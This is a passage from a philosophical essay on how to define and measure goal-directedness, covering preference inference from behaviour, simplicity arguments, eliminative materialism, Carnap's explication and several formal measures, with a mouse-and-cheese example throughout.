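On the ordinary explanation, the mouse is rational and has the reward *R*, so it always chooses the path with the higher number in the third column. On a perverse explanation, the mouse hates cheese and loves cats, so its reward is −*R*, but it is perfectly anti-rational and always chooses the path with the lower number in the last column. The mouse may also want nothing and follow a fixed rule (left, right and left in these three situations) whatever the rewards are.

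All three explanations fit every row. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, even if the only such planner ignores the reward.

The difference matters because someone who wants to help the mouse should bring cheese if the first explanation is right, a cat if the second is, and nothing if the third is. Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that would infer people's preferences from their behaviour and then act on them. They apply an earlier theorem to show that a machine with no information about which reward is right can't guarantee an average loss below half the worst possible loss. Suppose it has to choose between two gifts, each of which might be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person who receives it. The worst possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss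 to 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller one.

One could object that the perverse explanation is the ordinary one in different words. Maximising *R* and minimising −*R* are the same calculation, and engineers choose freely between maximising a benefit and minimising a loss. If a goal is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed, the mouse's goal is cheese under either description. This seems a good defence of that definition, though it doesn't establish what the mouse would be glad to receive.

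It doesn't work for milder kinds of irrationality, however. Suppose another mouse takes bread from the next square and leaves the cheese five squares away. It may like bread nearly as much as cheese, or it may much prefer cheese but be unable to plan more than two steps ahead. Neither explanation is perverse, and they attribute different preferences to the mouse.

### Whether simplicity helps

Preferring the simplest explanation rules out some of the contrived goals that fit a system's behaviour. Imagine a maze of 100 squares in which the cheese can be on any square. A list of the mouse's moves needs an entry for each combination of the mouse's position and the cheese's position, which makes 10,000 entries. Each entry is one of four directions and takes 2 bits, so the list takes 20,000 bits. A program that finds the shortest route to the cheese might take only 2,000 bits. By this standard,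 an explanation in which the environment tests the mouse against the full list is much worse than one in which the mouse wants cheese and can find its way.

But choosing the simplest explanation does not separate the reward from the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A planner and a reward together generate the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-rule explanation consists of the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. If the shortest program for the mouse's policy takes 2,000 bits, this explanation might take 2,010. The anti-rational explanation is about as long as the ordinary one, since it differs only by two minus signs.

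The fixed rule can be so short because it can be written as a program instead of a list. The shortest program for this mouse's policy finds routes to the cheese, and that same program can serve as the fixed rule whether or not we call it a planner. So Dennett and Orseau et al. can be right that goals often give the shortest description of behaviour. A short description can show that the mouse's behaviour is structured like a search for cheese, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese.

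Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would accept for human behaviour is more complex than these rivals, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The policy already includes what people paid, but not which part of the price was a mistake, so anyone who calls this a bias has to add how much each person would have paid without it and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

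This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, not a proof. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol 0, making it the simplest explanation. There is no generally accepted way to rule out such languages, although choosing one to get the right answer would require already knowing the answer.

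### Restricting the possible goals

Another reply is to consider only goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up and what it eats, and not goals about its own actions or its whole history. This rules out Shah's utility function, which rewards actions directly, and the woman's preference for a history with three swaps. It also limits which goals an observer can attribute to a mouse that keeps running round a ring of three squares. If one square were worth more than the others, the mouse would do better to stay there. So running in circles can be optimal only if the squares are all worth the same, and then anything else the mouse did on the ring would be optimal too.

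The restriction assumes that nobody cares how an outcome comes about, which is often false. Dancers and joggers go round in circles on purpose, and a chess player who wants to win doesn't usually want to win by cheating. An observer can add such goals to her list, but she must then decide which to allow. If she allows all of them, Shah's construction applies again.

Restricting goals to outcomes also doesn't rule out the anti-rational mouse, because hating cheese is as much about outcomes as liking it. To exclude that explanation, she could add a rule about what is worth wanting, like Dennett's starting list of basic desires, or assume that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Most people would accept both assumptions for a mouse, but they are harder to justify for an unfamiliar machine, which natural selection has not shaped to want food.

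### Drivers with no memory

The theorem about deterministic policies assumes that a system could follow any policy, but real systems have limited memories. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows what difference this makes with a version of a well-known problem in decision theory. An absent-minded driver is on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits and wants to leave at the second one. He has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. All he can do is leave at each exit with some fixed probability *p*. He succeeds only if he continues at the first exit and leaves at the second, so his chance of success is

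(1 − *p*) × *p*.

If he always leaves or always continues, the chance is 0. If he leaves one time in ten, it is 0.09, and it peaks at 0.25 when he tosses a fair coin at each exit. For a driver with no memory, tossing a fair coin is the only best policy. So once an observer allows for limited memory, random behaviour can be the best way to achieve a goal.

This lets us attribute goals to systems that the original theorem excludes. It also makes the random walker harder to classify, because a goalless walker steps left or right with the same probabilities as the driver continues or leaves. Someone who watched only their choices couldn't tell them apart.

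The driver also can't learn from what he does. If he kept track of his position, he would know after passing one exit that the next was the right one, and would always take it. Instead he tosses the coin again. An observer can say that he acts as if he had two exits ahead of him, but she would have to say the same after every exit, so she can't describe him as updating his beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this kind may eventually show which attributions are natural. For example, an observer might refuse to attribute a belief that the system could not store. That would rule out complicated invented goals for simple systems, but the observer could still say that a stone aims to avoid punishment for moving in any direction but down, because that goal requires no memory.

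Limits on computation similarly exclude a mouse that works from an impossibly long table, such as Block's. They don't exclude an anti-rational mouse, because finding the lowest of several numbers takes no longer than finding the highest. An observer also has to know a system's limits before she can use them to work out its goal, and she often has only its behaviour to judge them by. When the mouse took the bread, for example, she couldn't tell whether it had a short memory for plans or liked bread.

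### More mazes

The most practical reply is to watch the system in many different environments. The remaining ambiguities would be harmless, because they concern only the scale on which the rewards are measured.

Other ambiguities disappear with more trials. The mouse that passed up bread two squares away for cheese five squares away showed that it values the cheese at least 1.95 times as much as the bread. If the experimenter moves the bread to the next square, going for the cheese is optimal only if it is worth at least 2.44 times as much. If the mouse is rational and now takes the bread, it must value the cheese between 1.95 and 2.44 times as much, and further trials can narrow the range.

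Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give conditions under which an observer can recover the whole reward function, apart from an added constant. They assume that agents choose noisily, in broadly the same way as in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model. The noise reveals how strong a preference is. A perfect mouse always goes right, whether right is slightly or much better. A noisy mouse that goes right four times in five shows that right is better by ln (0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in the units of that model when β is 1.

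Even so, behaviour in one environment isn't enough, because a reward now can have the same effect as a larger reward later. In a simplified case, suppose that going right brings an extra reward *r*₁ at once and *r*₂ one step later, and that the mouse gives the later reward a weight of γ. Its choices then reveal only the total,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂.

If γ is 0.5 and the total is 3, the two rewards might be 3 and 0, or 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. If the same mouse becomes more patient, so that γ is 0.9, and the total rises to 3.8, only 2 and 2 fit. Cao and colleagues prove that two different values of γ are enough in general, and so are two environments that differ sufficiently. To use the first method, an experimenter would have to change an animal's patience without changing what it wants, and know γ in both cases.

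Their result depends on knowing how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann start from an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations can't help her. A mouse that hates cheese and always makes the worst choice runs to the cheese in every new maze, just like a mouse that loves cheese and always makes the best choice. Watching the mouse in more mazes can separate kinds of planner if she considers only a few. For example, she could put a very large piece of cheese five squares away. A mouse that can plan that far ahead might now leave the bread, but one that can plan only two steps ahead would not.

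She also has to know what the mouse believes. Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent understands its surroundings, and try to infer only what it wants. McGregor and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption. They prove that even a theorist who knows how the system would respond to every possible input is left with many different environments for which its deterministic policy is uniquely optimal. Some of these environments differ by far more than a change of scale, because they combine different beliefs with different goals.

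People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have derived them from observed behaviour alone.

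## Whether everyday judgement can support a definition

Philosophers and scientists who define goals rely on the same everyday judgements that people use when they agree about what a mouse wants. Nagel rejected Mayr's definition partly because it covered the knee reflex, which follows an inherited program but doesn't seem to aim at anything. Okasha points out that both men assumed they already knew which processes have goals and treated those cases as data a definition has to fit. If everyday judgement about goals is badly wrong, a definition that fits it will be wrong too.

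### A theory that science might replace

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that everyday judgement may well be this wrong. He regards folk psychology as a theory, like the old common-sense belief that a moving object soon stops unless something pushes it. People rarely state its laws, but he reconstructs several. One of them is roughly this:

If someone wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and can bring about *q*, then she brings about *q*, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another method.

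He compares such laws with the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The law of motion relates numbers, while the law about wanting relates propositions, such as that the cheese is on the right. People use both to explain and predict, and either could turn out to be false. If folk psychology is false enough, there are no beliefs and desires, just as there is no sphere of stars that circles the earth daily. This view is called *eliminative materialism*, and its supporters expect neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires rather than discover what they are.

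Churchland complains that folk psychology explains very little, and almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, how someone catches a ball on the run, or how infants and animals learn without language. He also thinks it has a poor history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they have since stopped explaining most of nature this way. We still explain human behaviour this way, and he thinks we do it hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience have grown into a single connected account of the human body, in which beliefs and desires have no place. He concludes only that scientists should take seriously the possibility that folk psychology will be replaced.

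Some philosophers reply that beliefs and desires belong to an abstract kind of organisation, which a mouse and a robot could share, so no discovery about brain cells could replace them. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended a hopeless theory against any evidence in the same way. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shine and melt. Faced with modern chemistry, a stubborn alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" only means tending to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with similar materials, whatever the thing is made of.

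Dennett's defence is that folk psychology describes how a rational agent ought to think, so people's failures to think that way don't refute it. Churchland replies that its laws use logical relations between propositions just as the gas laws use arithmetical relations between numbers, and the gas laws don't prescribe how a gas ought to behave. He adds that folk psychology credits people with only modest rationality. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's conclusion follows from his premises but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Even if they are right about folk psychology as a whole, experiments can refute particular attributions of goals, as devaluation tests do for rats that press a lever out of habit.

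Churchland's list of failures is less damaging than it looks, because people don't normally use desires to explain sleep or the mechanics of vision. A prediction that the mouse will go round the brick is no worse for leaving dreams unexplained. His claim that folk psychology had stagnated was already doubtful in 1981, when Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that made the everyday distinction between acting from desire and acting from habit testable. According to Okasha, "goal-directed" is now a common term in neuroscience and psychology. Scientists have therefore connected at least this part of folk psychology with the study of the brain, though they had to make it more precise first.

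Some of a theory's concepts can also remain useful after the theory fails. Chemists gave up the alchemists' spirits but kept the word "gold", because most of the metal that people called gold turned out to consist of one kind of atom. This discovery gave them a reason to exclude imitations that only looked like gold. The concept of a goal might remain useful in the same way if the things that seem to have goals share something equally important.

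### Whether things with goals have anything in common

Okasha asks whether systems with goals form a *natural kind*, meaning a class that exists in nature and not only in how we sort things. He gives three reasons for doubt. First, biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed", though they often talk about functions. Second, the supposed class is very mixed, including a tadpole turning into a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg, a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched and a person writing an article. Understanding how a salamander regrows its leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its way. Third, if people have an inborn tendency to see purposes, these processes may have nothing in common except the reaction they produce in us.

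The evidence for such a tendency is too weak to support this argument, since experiments on agency detection have not shown that people are generally inclined to see agents. But people do make mistakes in particular cases. Okasha describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that takes long detours to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments show that the spider decides which way to turn at each moment by a simple rule about whether it can see horizontal lines. But because it seems to study the terrain before setting out, as if planning a route, an observer might credit it with a plan and stop looking for the rule.

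The mistake in this case is about planning. The spider still reaches its prey by detours, so catching the prey can count as its goal under a definition based on persistence. The experiments are needed only if the definition requires an inner representation of the prey. Okasha thinks that other animals probably do have such representations. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, it would be odd for animals with similar nervous systems and a shared ancestry to have none. He mentions scrub jays, which put off hiding food while other birds are watching. Researchers who study them argue that explanations of this behaviour fail if they leave out beliefs and desires.

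He also suggests that things with goals could have inner representation in common. A system need not be conscious to represent the state it is aiming for, compare this with its present state and act to reduce the difference. Biologists have wanted to include the tadpole, but it would qualify only if something in its genes represented an adult frog, which is a controversial idea. The definition would therefore keep the salmon and the mouse but might exclude the tadpole, much as chemists excluded imitation gold.

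Evolutionary biologists often talk about goals without claiming that anything inside the animal represents them. They may say that a female rat kills malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, when they only mean that natural selection favoured this behaviour. Okasha defends such talk where an organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to its survival and reproduction. An ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite, lacks this unity. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The ant gains nothing from this, but the parasite needs to get inside a sheep, so a biologist who tried to explain everything the ant does by a single goal would misunderstand it.

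Cases like the ant are good evidence against the idea that talk of goals in biology is only bias. Bias alone would lead biologists to treat the infected ant as a single agent as readily as a healthy one. Instead, they can find out where that description fails and learn from those cases.

### This cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of that system. Two models may assign different goals to the same mouse and both predict its behaviour successfully. Rajcic and Søgaard say that researchers who probe for goals will of course find some.

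One of Rajcic and Søgaard's main arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to secure it and eat it later. Cream cheese might or might not do. In general, if *n* statements describe a goal, an observer needs some way to tell it apart from a goal with the same *n* statements and one more. They think this is very hard outside toy examples.

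Experiments can settle some of these questions. The table shows what a hungry mouse should do under three descriptions of its goal, if it notices each change.

| Test | If it wants this piece | If it wants any cheese | If it wants relief from hunger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the cheese for another piece | Loses interest | Runs to it | Runs to it |
| Swap the cheese for bread | Loses interest | Loses interest | Runs to it |
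| Feed the mouse bread until it is full, then offer the original cheese | Runs to it | Runs to it | Ignores it |

Other descriptions will still fit the results. If all the trials take place on weekdays, the mouse may want cheese, or it may want cheese on weekdays. A trial on a Sunday would distinguish these two, but one can always invent another untested condition. Scientists face the same problem with every general claim. Nobody has tested whether copper conducts electricity on every day of the year, but physicists reasonably prefer the simpler law that it always does. An observer can prefer the simpler goal for the same reason, although she still won't know which part of the mouse's behaviour comes from what it wants and which from how it plans.

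Some of the questions may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether someone who wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal right to it. Nothing in a mouse's life depends on this distinction, so its goal is probably not that specific. Okasha adds that reaching the cheese, eating it and becoming less hungry form a single causal chain, and that choosing one link as "the" goal is probably partly a matter of convention. But a measurement can be objective without being infinitely precise. A surveyor can measure a mountain's height to the nearest metre even though nobody can say exactly which grain of sand is the top.

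Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument is about systems that respond to each other. They imagine two mice that can both smell some cheese and watch each other move. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other may see this as a bluff or as a sign of a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, an observer has to model what it thinks about the other and what it thinks the other thinks about it. The number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. If each mouse goes left or right in every round, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten rounds and about a trillion after twenty.

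An exact calculation may therefore be impossible in practice, but the mice could still have definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something doesn't prove it absent. An observer could also use a rougher model. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people reason about one another's reasoning to only two or three levels, so a model of people could stop there too.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score always depends on a model. But a train's speed also depends on whether the observer is on the platform or on another train, and an observer who states which can still measure it objectively. Similarly, anyone who reports a goal-directedness score has to say which goals they considered and how they described the system's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this, since they don't reject the measures altogether and ask researchers to state their assumptions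 and use the measures only where appropriate.

Some researchers would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence without defining goals first. This would avoid some of the simplifications, but an observer would still have to decide how finely to specify a goal. She can't judge whether a mouse persists without deciding what it is trying to get. If she replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse gives up, it has failed to persist in seeking food but may have been perfectly persistent in seeking cheese.

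### How zoologists replaced "fish"

The sceptics show that the everyday concept of a goal is vague and sometimes misleading. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) would have seen this as a reason to replace the concept with a better one. He called this *explication* and described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

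Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once called whales fish because whales live in the sea and look like fish. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that excludes whales, and Gustafsson (2007) notes that Carnap used the Latin word *Piscis* for it to prevent confusion. The zoologists found that the narrower concept works better for biology, not that earlier speakers had been using their own word wrongly.

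The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out Carnap's four standards for a replacement, all of which are matters of degree:

- *Similarity*: it should preserve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose.
- *Exactness*: it should have clearer rules of use than the old concept.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should help people to state laws or to connect the subject with other successful theories.
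- *Simplicity*: it should be as simple as the other three standards allow.

On this view, everyday judgements are evidence about what a definition of a goal should cover, but a fruitful definition may contradict some of them. It makes no sense to ask for the one correct definition. Anyone replacing a concept first has to say which of its uses they want to keep. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined truth for sentences and left out the sense of "true" in "a true friend".

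One word can cover two concepts that need separate replacements. Carnap found this when he studied what it means for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The result confirms that the patient has the disease in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of making it probable. Carl Hempel had combined several plausible principles about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that some of the principles were true of one sense and some of the other, so nobody had to accept them all for the same sense.

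The word "goal-directed" also has two meanings. Okasha points out that Nagel and Mayr would count an insect's instinctive flight towards a light as goal-directed, whereas researchers on animal minds, who require something like a desire and a belief, use it as an example of behaviour that is not. A critic who says that insects have no desires is therefore not contradicting Nagel, and evidence that a rat has a representation of food does not refute a definition based on feedback.

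The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so a clearer question can replace a confused one. This reply works well for the question of whether a whale is a fish, but less well when someone asks whether a machine really wants anything and is told that it resists disturbances over a wide range. That answer is exact, but the person may have been asking whether the machine feels anything, which the new concept does not answer.

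### Five requirements for a definition of goal-directedness

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often argue that a system with goals of its own would be especially dangerous, so they have a practical reason to define what such a system is. Their writings, together with older work in psychology and philosophy, suggest five requirements:

1. The set of possible goals must be restricted. If any utility function counts, every system has a goal.
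2. Attributing a goal should help to explain and predict the system, and should help more as goal-directedness increases.
3. The system should adapt when its circumstances change.
4. It should take account of the distant consequences of its actions, and not only the immediate ones.
5. It needs some minimal ability to reach its goal, and a more goal-directed system should reach it more efficiently.

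Of these requirements, foresight is the least convincing as part of the everyday concept of a goal. A mouse that wants cheese now and never thinks about tomorrow still has a goal, and neither Dennett nor the psychologists who study habits require foresight. The requirement comes from writing about AI, where the worrying cases involve systems that make long-term plans.

The link with efficiency is also doubtful. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* is a system designed to rank its available actions and pick one at random from, for example, the best tenth. It is deliberately less efficient than a system that always takes the best action, but it may still pursue the same goal.

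Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a definition that deals with the first requirement mathematically. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for something. A policy has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are some utility function *U* and some beliefs for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

*K*(π′) ≥ *K*(*U*) + *D* + *g*,

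where *D* measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point. Doing that well must therefore take at least *g* more bits than it takes to specify the goal and the beliefs. Suppose that specifying a mouse's goal and beliefs takes 300 bits, and that no program shorter than 2,000 bits finds the cheese as reliably. The mouse then scores at least 1,700.

The rule "always move down" might take only 20 bits, in which case a falling stone could not score more than 20 for any goal. Shah's utility function, which rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, scores near zero because it contains the whole policy and so takes about as many bits. No general method can calculate *K*, and its value depends on the programming language, so the definition is exact but not easy to apply.

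Researchers disagree about whether definitions should be tested against requirements of this kind. Kosoy has compared intuitions to experimental data. In this view, a definition should agree with intuitions in simple, obvious cases, and rejecting one intuition requires solid support from the others. Critics answer that the definition is meant to help assess arguments about the dangers of AI. They would look for whichever definition makes those arguments work and, if none does, conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shah wants a definition for the same purpose but doubts that one based on how people explain behaviour would reveal much about the risk.

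Defenders of the tests say that nobody could check every possible definition to show that none makes the arguments work. They think it is easier to make precise what people already seem to mean and then see whether the arguments work with that definition. The critics reply that trying to build a definition that supports the arguments would provide better evidence.

In Carnap's terms, one side gives more weight to similarity and the other to fruitfulness. A definition that only matches intuitions may be useless. Tailoring the definition to an argument may make the argument valid, but its proponent must then show that real systems meet the definition, and can no longer rely on people ordinarily saying that those systems have goals.

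### The test cases compared

The next table applies this approach to the six simple systems and to Scheffler's cat, which waits at a hole from which no mouse comes. "Agrees" means a definition gives the ordinary answer, shown in brackets at the top of the column. "No verdict" means the answer depends on a choice the definition leaves to the observer. People disagree about thermostats, so the last column gives each definition's answer instead. Some entries come from applying a definition to a case its inventors did not discuss.

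| Definition | Stone (no goal) | Ball in a bowl (no goal) | Random walker (no goal) | Mouse seeking cheese (goal) | Chess program (goal) | Cat at an empty hole (goal) | Thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett: a goal gives the best predictions | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Borderline |
| Orseau and colleagues: agents and devices | No verdict | No verdict | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | No verdict | Borderline |
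| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | No verdict | No verdict | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Departs | Goal, if switching counts as a choice |
| Nagel: persistence and plasticity | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | No verdict | Goal |
| Flint: optimizing systems | Agrees, or nearly | Departs slightly | Agrees | Agrees, but includes the maze | Agrees | Departs | Goal, with the room |
| Kenton and colleagues: adaptation | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, if it can learn | Departs, unless it can learn | Agrees, over many days | Goal only with its designers |
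| Inner representation | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Disputed |

Dennett's definition agrees with ordinary judgement everywhere, but it is the least exact. It doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against effort, or how many wrong predictions to allow. People can still be wrong under this definition. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords from what users typed and turned their statements into questions. Some users quickly became attached to it, as if it understood them. For Dennett they were mistaken, because a short list of ELIZA's rules predicts its behaviour better than any account of what it wants.

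The measures proposed by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues are much more exact, but whether they exclude a stone depends on how the observer sets them up. If she sets them up to exclude it, she is relying on her everyday judgement that a stone has no goals. Their agreement with that judgement is therefore not evidence for either measure.

The ball in the bowl is the closest parallel to the whale. Flint wants a class that includes anything that can reliably push its surroundings towards a particular state. For that purpose, it makes sense to overrule ordinary judgement and put the ball at the bottom of a scale, with robots higher up. Someone who wants to know which things act for reasons gains nothing from including the ball and would do better with Nagel's definition.

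The definitions also disagree about the chess program, but for a different reason. Suppose somebody rewires the board so that every piece the program moves to the left goes to the right. A program that cannot learn will keep choosing its usual moves and lose. Most people would say it is still trying to win but doesn't know about the wiring. Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent only together with its programmers. That classification helps explain why the program has its policy, but an opponent should still treat the program as if it wanted to win.

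It would be a mistake to overrule the ordinary judgement that a cat waiting for a mouse has a goal. MEG and Flint's definition both depart from that judgement when no mouse comes, because the cat then cannot catch one. But the everyday distinction between wanting something and being in a position to get it is useful, because it predicts that the cat will pounce if a mouse appears. Adams and Dickinson also relied on this distinction in their devaluation test. Zoologists learned more by overruling ordinary judgement when they reclassified whales, but nobody would learn anything by deciding that the waiting cat has no goal.

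### Whether people agree with the measures

The table's entries for ordinary judgement are what most people would probably say, but nobody has checked them by asking people about all seven systems. Orseau and colleagues did not compare their measure with human judgements in 2018, and no published study since then seems to have compared either their measure or MEG with such judgements.

The most closely related experiments address other questions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum asked people which goal an agent had, so every answer assumed that it had one. Marchesi and colleagues asked people to explain the actions of a humanoid robot, and found that they slightly preferred explanations based on its design to those based on its mental states. These responses involve a judgement about whether to treat the robot as an agent, but the researchers did not compare that judgement with a measure of how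 agent-like the robot's behaviour was.

Judgements of random movement suggest that people and a formal measure would sometimes disagree if compared directly. In the experiment by Maij and colleagues, people called over half of the random clips intentional, whereas the measure of Orseau and colleagues classified a random path as a device. The displays differed, so the results are not strictly comparable. But if people also called Orseau's path intentional, the measure's classification should stand, because the experimenters know that the steps were random. Most people would presumably change their minds once they learned this. It matters more that a definition fits what people say when they know the facts than what they say after a few seconds of watching.

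The paths that did lead to a balloon would make a more interesting test, because the measure gave higher odds of being an agent to the triangle that wandered to its balloon than to the one that went straight there. If people judge by efficiency, as infants seem to, they may well find the direct path more purposeful. The measure would then be assessing something different from what people judge.
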